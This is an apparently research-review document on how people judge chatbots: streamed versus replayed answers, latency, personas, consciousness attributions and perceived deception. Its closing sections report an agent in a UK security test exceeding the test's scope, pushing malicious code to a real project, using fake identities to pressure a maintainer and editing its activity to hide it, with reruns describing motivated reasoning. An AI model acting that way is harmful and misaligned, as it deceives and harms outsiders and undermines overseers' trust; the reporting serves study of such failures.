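The researchers also compared votes on 265 stored texts that had received such votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of the time when it streamed as a fresh answer and 29% when it was replayed and appeared at once. In the optional labels attached to their votes, voters were 23 points less likely to call the replayed text complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Voters choose the labels along with the vote, so some may have picked a winner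 first and then looked for reasons.

The comparison of identical texts was not randomised. Each text appeared first as a fresh answer and later as a replay, to different visitors and beside different rivals. The random draw doesn't have this weakness and gave a similar result, so the later visitors or rivals are unlikely to explain the difference. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also checked that, for the same model and prompt, fresh and replayed answers were of similar length and went to similar visitors. The penalty was still 24.7 points without prompts that depended on the date, so stale information doesn't explain it either.

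Other features of the site limit what the votes can show about ordinary chatbots:

- The two answers appeared together, once both models had begun. Visitors therefore waited equally long for the first word of each, and the votes do not test the kind of delay that Tan and colleagues studied.
- A replay usually sat beside an answer that was still growing. Among fresh answers beside other fresh answers, 5.6% received a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. People normally see one answer at a time, so the smaller penalty is probably the better guide to everyday use.
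- Only prompts that several visitors had typed could trigger a replay, and many were short questions such as the capital of France. The ten most common prompts supplied 62% of the answers in the experiment.
- Most visitors did not vote. Across all the answers in the experiment, including those without a vote, a replay lowered the share that won by 1.5 points, from 11.2%.

Visitors who suspected that an instant answer was canned were right, because the site had looked it up. The lookup theory would have correctly described half the screen here. These visitors may have judged the same words to be a worse answer because of where they came from, which would have been a mistake.

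### Answers slowed by busy servers

In the same paper, Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested whether visitors give more credit to an answer that streams for longer. Simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading, because hard questions take longer and some of the best models are slow. They therefore measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for that model and that amount of text, and used only the part of this delay that they could predict from other visitors' waits for the same model on the same day. If a model was slow for everyone else that day, its provider was probably busy, which has little to do with what any one visitor asked.

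An analysis of 80,205 votes between streamed answers found no detectable advantage for the slower answer. When an answer took twice as long, its estimated chance of winning fell by about 2 points, with a 95% interval from a 5.4-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. The data therefore provide stronger evidence against a large benefit from slowness than against a penalty. A version of the analysis that did not account for which model was on the left did find a penalty.

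Slow answers did make visitors less likely to continue after the vote. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

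The researchers found a similar but less consistent pattern in nearly 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat. When they looked only at slowness caused by congestion, the effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models but not for GPT-4 and later models. Busy periods may also have slowed the whole website, and users may have left because of that. Some users may also have stopped asking questions because they already had what they needed.

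Congestion typically changed the arena's waiting times by only about 10%, so the congestion-based estimates for a doubling depend on the assumption that larger delays have proportionally larger effects. The pattern in the slowest fifth suggests that this assumption does not hold, at least for follow-up questions.

### Why the laboratory and field results differ

Tan and colleagues found a benefit from waiting and the French data showed none, but the waits were different. In the laboratory, the delay came before the first word, and the text then streamed at a fixed pace. On compar:IA, congestion could both delay the first word and slow the streaming. The site held back both answers until both models had started, so visitors could not tell which model had caused the initial wait and had no reason to credit either.

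The laboratory participants sent about as many prompts after 20-second waits as after 2-second ones. Visitors to compar:IA also behaved differently, probably because they could close the page whenever they liked, while the laboratory participants were paid to finish three tasks.

The gap between Zhou and colleagues' results and the compar:IA votes is harder to explain. The fast style in Zhou and colleagues' study showed the text almost all at once, and it scored 0.14 points lower on quality than the medium style, or about 0.17 standard deviations. If people rated two texts independently, a difference of that size would put the medium-speed text ahead about 55% of the time. On compar:IA, the streamed answer beat the replayed one in 78% of the votes that picked a winner.

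The side-by-side display probably explains part of this gap, because the penalty was much smaller when a replay appeared beside another replay. Voters might also rely on small impressions when the answers are similar, but the penalty was at least as large for long answers, which give voters more to compare. The effect had the same direction in both studies, but its size in an ordinary chatbot remains uncertain.

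Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow the tools' answers, though they warn that this could amount to deception. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng advise against adding delay. Their advice has better support, because an artificial pause doesn't improve the answer, and its main known benefit is a gain of a third of a point on a seven-point scale of thoughtfulness.

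### Effort or easier reading

The experiments show that the way text is delivered can change how people judge identical words, but not that people hold a theory about how hard the machine is working. The idea that users take speed as a sign of competence has the least support, since instant answers on compar:IA lost and voters called them incorrect more often. That loss is predicted both by the idea that users value visible work and by the idea that streaming makes text easier to read. Both ideas also predict no benefit from streaming slower than a comfortable pace.

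The evidence for a theory of effort comes mainly from what people say. Some of Tan and colleagues' participants wrote about an AI that was thinking, and Buell and Norton's participants reported more effort when they watched a website search. The evidence for easier reading is that comfort closely matched quality in the writing experiment, and that text visibly in progress but hard to follow got low ratings. Easier reading is therefore a slightly better explanation of streaming's effects. But it can't explain why a later first word made answers seem more thoughtful, because text streamed at the same speed for everyone in that experiment.

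People who take a delay as a sign of deliberation are sometimes right, since longer reasoning takes more time and tends to improve accuracy. In these studies, however, the delay came from an experimenter's timer, a preset typing speed or a busy provider, and people could not tell these delays from the delay of a model working through a problem.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose an experiment that could test whether people prefer unfolding text because of their beliefs about the model's effort or because it is easier to read. All readers would see the same answer over the same length of time, either unfolding at a readable pace or arriving mostly in a final burst. The researchers would tell half of them that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model does. If those readers had a weaker preference for unfolding text but still found it comfortable to read, beliefs about effort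 would be the likely cause. If their preference stayed the same, the likely cause would be easier reading. The researchers would also ask how likely a specific claim in the answer was to be true, because a voter who clicks "incorrect" may not have doubted any particular fact.

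## Experiments on personas and on teaching how models work

People can enjoy watching an answer stream without believing anything about the effort behind it, and they can thank a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) recounts how Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass showed in 1996 that people respond socially to computers even when they know that computers are not human. That response is largely automatic, whereas someone who says on reflection that a chatbot thinks or feels holds a considered belief. A persona might produce either the automatic response or the considered belief without the other.

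*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) measured automatic and considered anthropomorphism separately, calling them mindless and mindful. Giving the chatbot a more personal presentation affected mindless anthropomorphism but had no detectable effect on the mindful kind. The experiment was small, and the effect on mindless anthropomorphism was not significant when the researchers analyzed each version of the chatbot's appeal separately.

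### Names, voices and expressed feelings

A 2007 theory by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo helps explain why personas work. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarizes it, people attribute human qualities to a thing more readily when their knowledge of humans comes to mind and seems to apply, when they want to predict what the thing will do, and when they lack human company. A name, the word "I", an expression of sympathy and a remembered detail normally come from a person, so they bring that knowledge to mind. These cues also give users a familiar way to predict a system whose workings they can't see.

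The word "I" has a limited effect on its own. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and replied in text or in text with speech. Speech made the system seem more human and its information seem more accurate. "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk in only one context. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, varied the same two features with 1,530 adults, and the youngest, aged 18 to 26, gave consistently lower ratings. A voice is not evidence of accuracy, so people who trusted the spoken answers more were mistaken. But speech doesn't necessarily affect people's lives more than text does. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week trial in which voice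 and text did not differ significantly in their effects on loneliness or on time spent with other people.

What a chatbot writes about itself has a clearer effect on judgments of consciousness. Kang and Yun (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, had 123 people judge 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. The model seemed more conscious in passages where it reflected on itself or expressed its own emotions, and less conscious in passages that emphasised knowledge. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) calls the result for knowledge surprising, because earlier theories treat competence as part of what makes something seem human. Perhaps people now expect a machine to know a great deal, so knowledge no longer makes it seem like a person.

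### A few minutes and four weeks

Changing the persona can make a chatbot seem more human without making it seem more conscious. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o. One version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, factual replies. The most humanlike version had a name (Alex, in English), a human emoji, an informal and warm manner and varying response speeds. It scored 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness, but ratings of its consciousness, intelligence and competence did not change significantly. Participants also wrote more to it but did not entrust it with more points in a trust game.

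Ratings of consciousness may have had little room to rise. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 75% then rated it as conscious. When asked in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants more often named the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and its speed (23%). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues infer that the survey question itself prompts many people to rate the chatbot as conscious. That is plausible, but the open question asked about cues, so someone who believed the chatbot was conscious could still have answered by describing the conversation.

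Longer exposure can change considered beliefs as well. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers $v$ that they added to the numbers $h$ the model computes internally:

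$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the model joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of its own and tried to build a relationship, while at $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal.

On scales from 0 to 100, people who had used the warm versions rated AI 11.0 points higher than users of the cold versions on how conscious it seems, and 4.9 points higher on whether it really is conscious. The second measure also covered emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. Most participants still did not believe that AI is conscious. The persona changed how conscious AI seemed about twice as much as it changed belief that AI is conscious, so surveys that measure only whether a chatbot "seems" conscious will exaggerate how many people believe it is.

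The 4.9-point difference is between warm versions and deliberately cold ones, so switching from an ordinary chatbot to a warm one would probably have a smaller effect. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at $\lambda = 0.28$, which is already on the warm side.

In a separate group that had only one conversation, the warm versions had no significant effect on whether people believed AI is conscious. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief changes only with repeated exposure. However, this group answered the final questions a month after its conversation, so a short-lived effect could have faded. The researchers also didn't assign people at random to the one-conversation and four-week studies.

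The trial also varied the model's memory. Giving the model access to participants' earlier conversations raised the impression of consciousness by 4.5 points. Participants whose model had no such access still took warmth as a sign that the chatbot knew them, rating the warm versions 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones.

### Videos about machines, tools and companions

People also learn what to think of chatbots from advertisements, news reports and other messages about AI. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three such messages in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, a paper for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups of nearly equal size. One group watched no video. The other three each watched a different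 video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

The three videos had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and explanation of how models learn from data. The rest of each video followed one of three ways of explaining behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described. The machine video explained the mechanism that generates text, the tool video covered the tasks models are good for, and the companion video described models as potential social partners with intentions.

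Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 capacities. A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups: cognitive (such as remembering and reasoning), emotional (including having intentions and being self-aware), and physiological (such as feeling tired).

| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
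| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised participants' ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so participants had generalised from what they heard. They still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

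The machine video did not measurably raise or lower attributions. People who saw no video gave an average rating of 2.44 across all 40 capacities, and the published averages imply about 2.38 for the machine and tool groups together, a difference well within the margin of error. Ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall, though ratings of emotional capacities had little. A short account of the mechanism evidently did not persuade people that language models can't reason or remember.

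The survey had no answer key, so we can't tell which group was more accurate. For example, "remembering things" might mean keeping text in the context, which models do, or recalling an experience. A higher rating for cognitive capacities could therefore reflect either a better or a worse understanding of what models can do.

The companion group attributed more of a mind to language models than the tool group did, but rated its trust in their outputs lower (4.31 compared with 4.77). Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of the capacities (4.95 compared with 4.47 without a video), although the average ratings hardly changed. Some of that confidence may have been an illusion of understanding like the one Rozenblit and Keil found with zippers and locks.

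### Reliance after the videos

In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. A fictitious chatbot called Theta supplied an answer and an explanation for each. Half of its answers were wrong, and its explanations contradicted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

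The companion video again raised attributions, but the videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. Participants chose Theta's answer 75.8% of the time without a video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video.

Contradictions made participants more cautious, and the effect was largest in the machine group. Agreement fell from 85.2% for consistent responses to 62.3% for contradictory ones across the sample, and from 87.3% to 57.1% in the machine group. Chen, Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine helps people stay vigilant.

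This is evidence that the machine group reacted more strongly to contradictions, but not that it relied on Theta more appropriately. Contradictory explanations accompanied right and wrong answers equally often, so rejecting them would not by itself help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction probably makes an error more likely, so the extra caution would be useful.

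Using Theta also seemed to lower some people's opinion of what language models can do. Among participants who had watched the companion or tool video, those who rated the capacities after the questions gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them before. The evidence for the companion group is weak ($p = 0.042$), and the effect was not significant across all four groups. But half of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers, so people could reasonably conclude that such a system reasons badly.

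### Looking inside a model

Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a browser tool that lets people without technical training experiment on a model's internal computations. It adapts two techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output.

One method, the logit lens, converts the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for a token into the words those numbers most closely match, roughly as if the model had to make its prediction at that layer. PatchLens shows these words in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer.

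The other technique, activation patching, tests whether the model uses what a cell contains. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", Llama-3.1-70B continues with "Rome". The user then drags a cell from the model's run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" onto the same layer of the Colosseum grid. With a cell from layer 20, the answer changes to "Paris". The copied numbers therefore carried enough information to change the answer, though the model may also hold that information elsewhere.

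To test the tool, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people with no formal AI background to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established interactive guide to the parts of a small language model. They analysed results from 61 people, 32 of whom had used PatchLens. Afterwards, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions, including one on the difference between producing an answer and retrieving it, which people who hold the lookup theory confuse.

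PatchLens users got 7.4 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favour of PatchLens, so PatchLens may have taught users less and is unlikely to have taught them much more. The experiment had no test beforehand and no group without a tool, so it can't show how much anyone learned from either tool.

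PatchLens users did especially badly on how producing an answer differs from retrieving one and how a confident answer differs from a correct one. They also overestimated their understanding most on these topics. Only one question tested the first difference, but the demonstration may partly explain the poor result. Someone who sees one dragged cell turn "Rome" into "Paris" could easily think the cell stores a fact.

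The tool did change what people tried. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort. One user tested the model's memory with "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". This is a good test of a folk theory, but the result applies only to the model on its own, because a chatbot with saved memories might well give the right name.

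Earlier studies found mixed results on whether such lessons improve people's use of chatbots. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru that gave people a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails. The lesson did not stop people from adopting wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the right ones. By contrast, a two-hour workshop studied by O. Clerc and colleagues helped students judge answers more accurately. The workshop was longer and taught students to question a chatbot's answers, which may matter more than knowing how the model works.

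Lincroft and colleagues did not measure mind attribution, so it remains unknown whether looking inside a model changes beliefs about its mind. In Kang and Yun's survey, people who knew more about language models rated AI consciousness as more likely. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that technical knowledge makes people more sceptical.

### Whether the attribution is an error

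*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that it is. It proposes changing the signs of inner life in a chatbot's text while keeping the underlying system the same. If people's judgments of consciousness change with the text, those judgments are evidence about how people attribute minds, not about the machine. Kang and Yun's results fit this description because every passage came from the same model.

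The argument is a good reason to distrust the judgments, but it doesn't show that they are false. People also judge one another's pain by what others say and show, and those judgments can be wrong in either direction, yet no one concludes that pain doesn't exist. Deciding whether a chatbot is conscious would require evidence about the system itself.

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, separates the question of whether an attribution is well supported from the question of whether the person making it is to blame. Peters holds that there is little evidence that current chatbots are conscious. But the sentence "it is conscious" can express very different attitudes, and he assesses them differently:

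| Attitude behind the words | Example | Peters's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | A company advertises a chatbot that "cares" and says elsewhere that it isn't sentient | Blameworthy, since it misleads others |
| Conformity | A survey respondent gives the answer that seems expected | Harmless to the speaker's own thinking |
| Allegiance | A fan says it to support an online community | Blameworthy, since it misleads others |
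| Imagination | A user plays along to enjoy the conversation | Harmless |
| Acceptance | Someone treats the chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without judging that it is | Harmless if they make this clear |
| In-between belief | Someone sincerely says it but reacts otherwise in indirect tests | Borderline irrational |
| Belief open to evidence | A first-time user infers it from the conversation | Reasonable, even if false |
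| Biased belief or delusion | A user explains away all the evidence against it | Irrational, but sometimes innocent |

The term "epistemic innocence" in the last row comes from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it significantly helps a person gain or keep knowledge and no less irrational belief available to them would do the same. Peters's example is a newcomer who still thinks a chatbot is conscious after an expert has denied it. The belief helps the newcomer make sense of the conversation and stay curious, while the expert's account seems unintelligible to them. The same belief would not be innocent in a software developer who understands the expert's account, or in someone who knows roughly how chatbots work but ignores it because believing is more fun.

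Innocence depends on circumstances that other people can change. Peters argues that the more companies design chatbots to seem conscious, the more responsibility they bear, because the design makes it harder for users to consider that the chatbot is not conscious. A clear explanation could make that easier, and the newcomer who still refused to consider it would no longer be excused. Peters also largely assumes the benefits in the example. A user might stay just as curious after learning that the chatbot is probably not conscious.

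### Sincere belief and figurative talk

Most surveys can't distinguish between the attitudes Peters describes. The 75% who rated GPT-4o as conscious could include people who believed it, people who were describing how the conversation felt, and people who gave the answer they thought was expected. Asking separately whether AI "seems" and "is" conscious, as Kirk and colleagues did, helps identify the second group but not the third.

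Behaviour is also hard to interpret as evidence of what users believe. At the end of their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They gave up time to do it, so it was more than a survey answer. But people say goodbye out of habit, affection or playfulness, none of which requires believing that the chatbot will notice.

On Peters's account, a sincere belief affects a person's other conclusions and decisions. Researchers could therefore ask people who say a chatbot is conscious what follows from that claim, for example whether deleting the chatbot would harm it, then present evidence against consciousness and ask again. Someone who was speaking figuratively should reject the implication at once. An open-minded believer should become less sure, while a biased believer would look for reasons to dismiss the evidence.

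### Confident denial

Peters treats the consciousness of current chatbots as an empirical question on which people can err in both directions. They may see a mind that isn't there or overlook one that is, and how much evidence they demand depends partly on which mistake they think is worse. Suppose the probability that a system is conscious is $p$, wrongly treating it as conscious costs $A$, and wrongly treating it as unconscious costs $B$. Treating it as conscious then has the lower expected cost when

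$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If overlooking a conscious system would be nine times as bad as the opposite mistake, the threshold is 10%.

This calculation supports taking precautions more clearly than it supports believing that the chatbot is conscious. Peters allows that such values may also set the threshold for belief, as many philosophers of science hold. But how bad a mistake would be doesn't make consciousness more likely. Someone who puts the probability at 10% should say that the chatbot probably isn't conscious, even while treating it with care.

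The same reasoning applies to people who deny that a chatbot could be conscious. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence of consciousness in current chatbots, and that some call the evidence inconclusive. Little evidence for consciousness is strong evidence against it only if a conscious chatbot would probably have produced more. The chatbot's own statements can't settle the question, because training shapes its denials of consciousness as much as its claims to it. Saying that it "only predicts the next word" doesn't settle the question either, because that describes the model's output, not the process inside the model that produces it.

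People who deny that a model has feelings may also deny that it has certain abilities. For example, someone might reason that a model can't plan or pursue a goal because it feels nothing, but a model could feel nothing and still do both. Chen, Kim and colleagues' participants mostly avoided this mistake, rating cognitive capacities at 4.60 on average and emotional ones at 1.75.

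## Interviews and incident reports on perceived deception

Some people reason that a chatbot can't deceive anyone because it has no mind. Others notice that it said something false and conclude that it lied. Whether either group is right depends partly on what they mean by deception.

If a chatbot gives a student a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, the reference is a false statement, whatever caused it. The product's design may also mislead the student if it shows invented references in the same layout and confident tone as real ones. Deception in the strict sense means causing a false belief to serve a goal. The chatbot would have deceived the student if, for example, it invented the reference so that the student would stop asking for one. The student would see the same text in all three cases.

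| | What it requires | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The answer is wrong | Check the answer against the facts |
| Misleading design | The product's presentation leads people to a false belief, whether or not anyone planned it | Change the presentation and see whether people's beliefs change |
| Strict deception | The system causes a false belief because this serves a goal | Show that the falsehood depends on the goal |

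In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (October 2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues quote a more demanding definition, in which the deceiver must also believe the opposite of what it wants its target to believe. They argue that language models can't meet it because they can't plan, reason or form a picture of what someone else believes. The less demanding definition leaves open whether a machine has beliefs. It requires only that the falsehood be a means to something the system is pursuing, which researchers can test by changing the goal or the facts.

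### ChatGPT users who had received false answers

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and said it had given them deceptive responses. They interviewed 12 of these people in January and February 2024. The study is about "banal" deception, the media scholar Simone Natale's term for false beliefs that arise from the way people use a technology, without any intention on the machine's part. This covers false statements and misleading design, but not strict deception.

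The survey listed five kinds of deceptive response. Of the respondents, 54% had received oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information, 40% factual inaccuracies, 27% misleading implications and 16% fabricated stories. Half had come across deceptive responses while using ChatGPT for research. The two most common kinds would hardly count as deception in everyday speech, since an answer can be out of date simply because the training data ended in 2021. The researchers chose the categories and called all of them deceptive, so the percentages don't show that anyone thought ChatGPT had lied. They also don't show how common these experiences are among all users, because only people who had had one could take part.

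The interviews are better evidence of what people meant. Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it lacks consciousness. One of them, an engineer, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

Only six interviewees offered a reason for the false answers. One suggested that ChatGPT misreads words in the prompt, and another blamed errors in its training data. Three thought that it tries to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are accurate. "Tries" could mean that training rewarded plausible answers, which would explain how false statements can arise without deception, or that the chatbot has the right answer and gives a more pleasing one, which would be deception. The interviewees may never have needed to decide which they meant.

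A marketing manager asked ChatGPT for current thought leaders in the industry and received a list that mixed real people with made-up ones. Many interviewees found such mixtures especially troublesome because they couldn't tell which parts to believe. A system that generates one likely name after another could produce this list without aiming to hide the false names among the real ones, though a skilled liar might also mix truth and falsehood this way.

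The nine who denied that ChatGPT deceives intentionally were probably right about the mistakes they had seen. Their reasoning is weaker, because it would also rule out deception by a model that pursues a goal without being conscious.

### Blame and changes in use

When the survey asked who was responsible for misleading answers, 50% chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. Interviewees could name more than one party. Eight named the developers, five the company that runs the product and four the users. Only one, a civil servant, blamed ChatGPT. He said he dealt "directly with ChatGPT" and had not considered that anyone else might be involved. Similarly, none of the people who drew the path of their data for Wang and colleagues included OpenAI.

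People can blame ChatGPT without thinking it intended to deceive, just as they can blame a faulty brake for an accident. The 21% may therefore include both people who suspected a motive and people who thought the product was bad.

After receiving deceptive responses, 54% of respondents kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Eight interviewees used it less for the kind of task that had gone wrong, and one of them went back to Google. Nine decided whether to check an answer based on how much was at stake. These are sensible reactions to an unreliable tool, and they fit what most participants said about its incompetence. People who thought ChatGPT was deceiving them on purpose would have had reason to distrust it more widely, including on tasks it usually did well.

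However, a solicitor who said he checked almost every response in detail also admitted that he would accept an answer on an unfamiliar subject as the truth. He was therefore most likely to trust ChatGPT on subjects he knew too little about to notice a mistake. After getting false answers, four interviewees trusted ChatGPT less, while a few others came to trust it more as they learned what it was good at.

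*The Siren Song of LLMs* looked more directly at misleading design. Its 34 participants read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if it steered people towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt, even if no designer had intended this. Participants readily noticed false authority, commercial agendas, intrusive questions and baseless agreement. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which look like normal chatbot behaviour. They would probably miss more in everyday use, where they have no neutral reply for comparison.

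Most participants resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants assigned responsibility to companies and developers, the model or users, and often described it as shared or unclear.

A single reply can fit several of these views. A flattering answer might come from a company that wants people to keep chatting, or it might be a side effect that nobody wanted. The paper cites an experiment in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to agree with users and less reliable. A user who sees only the flattery can't tell which explanation is right, so they can't be confident about whose motive it reflects.

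Technical knowledge may influence how people explain odd output. Amon Rapp and colleagues (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, found that novices interpreted nonsensical output as the model acting on its own, while experts saw an error. Error is the better default explanation for nonsense, which rarely serves any goal, but an expert who treats every oddity as an error could miss behavior that does serve one. Zhan and colleagues' interviewees described how ChatGPT works in similar terms however much they said they knew about it, so expertise may matter less when the output is wrong but makes sense.

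### Asking a chatbot why it made a mistake

People naturally ask a chatbot what went wrong after it gives a false answer. A student might ask about a reference they can't find, or a senator might question the chatbot as if it were a witness. The model generates its reply the same way it generates any other. It can't look up how it produced the earlier answer because the product keeps no record of that for it to consult.

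The model processes the earlier conversation when it writes the explanation, and its internal numbers may carry some information about how it arrived at the false answer. But nothing ensures that the model uses this information in the explanation or reports it correctly. An explanation written afterwards played no part in producing the answer, and even reasoning text written beforehand often leaves out what influenced the answer, as the hint experiments showed.

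The wording of a user's question can also influence the chatbot's explanation. A model trained to be agreeable may well confess if asked "Why did you lie to me?", while "Is the second reference correct?" is more likely to get a simple correction. Two users who see the same mistake could therefore form opposite theories about whether the chatbot lied, each apparently confirmed by its reply.

An explanation produced in this way can still be true. A chatbot might correctly write that an event happened after its training data ended, because the system prompt includes the cutoff date. The user then has a claim to check, much like any other the chatbot makes.

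An apology is also poor evidence that the next answer will be better. Most of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees had tried to correct ChatGPT. Five saw no improvement, and the four who did had all given it explicit instructions. One user found that each further instruction made the result "more murky".

### Fake accounts in a UK security test

Sometimes, however, deception is the right description. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

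In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the submission. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a "goal-directed" by-product of pursuing the task. The conduct fits the strict definition well, because accounts that seem to belong to different people create a false belief about who supports the code, and that belief could help get the code approved. A mistake about the code would not explain why the agent used the accounts.

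Anthropic came to a similar view of its own model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of fake identities to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's wording carries some weight because a company has good reason to describe such conduct as a malfunction instead.

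The test conditions were unusual, so the incident provides little evidence about how often a consumer chatbot deceives the person using it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, since the agent also behaved this way in some runs that included the necessary instructions.

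In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions affected the real world. During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" and said they were simulated. If it believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its dishonesty was less serious, but the fake accounts would still have been deceptive, just as bluffing against a computer at poker is still bluffing.

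### Reruns of the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mistaken belief about the maintainer could explain Mythos 5's attack. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's earlier text with a summary so that the context doesn't overflow. The AISI researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the agent was on the real internet.

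Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. A simulator responded to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers then added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

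Correcting the mistake about the maintainer changed the model's answers but not its conduct, so the mistake is a poor explanation for the attack. The explicit prohibition, by contrast, stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples. Mythos 5's conduct apparently depended more on whether the summary contained a prohibition than on whom the attack would harm.

The researchers also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 treated this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested. As it got further into the task, it also became more likely to answer that the maintainer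 was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", by which they mean that the model favours whichever conclusion lets it continue with its approach. They think the motive is probably to complete the assigned task. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid arguments.

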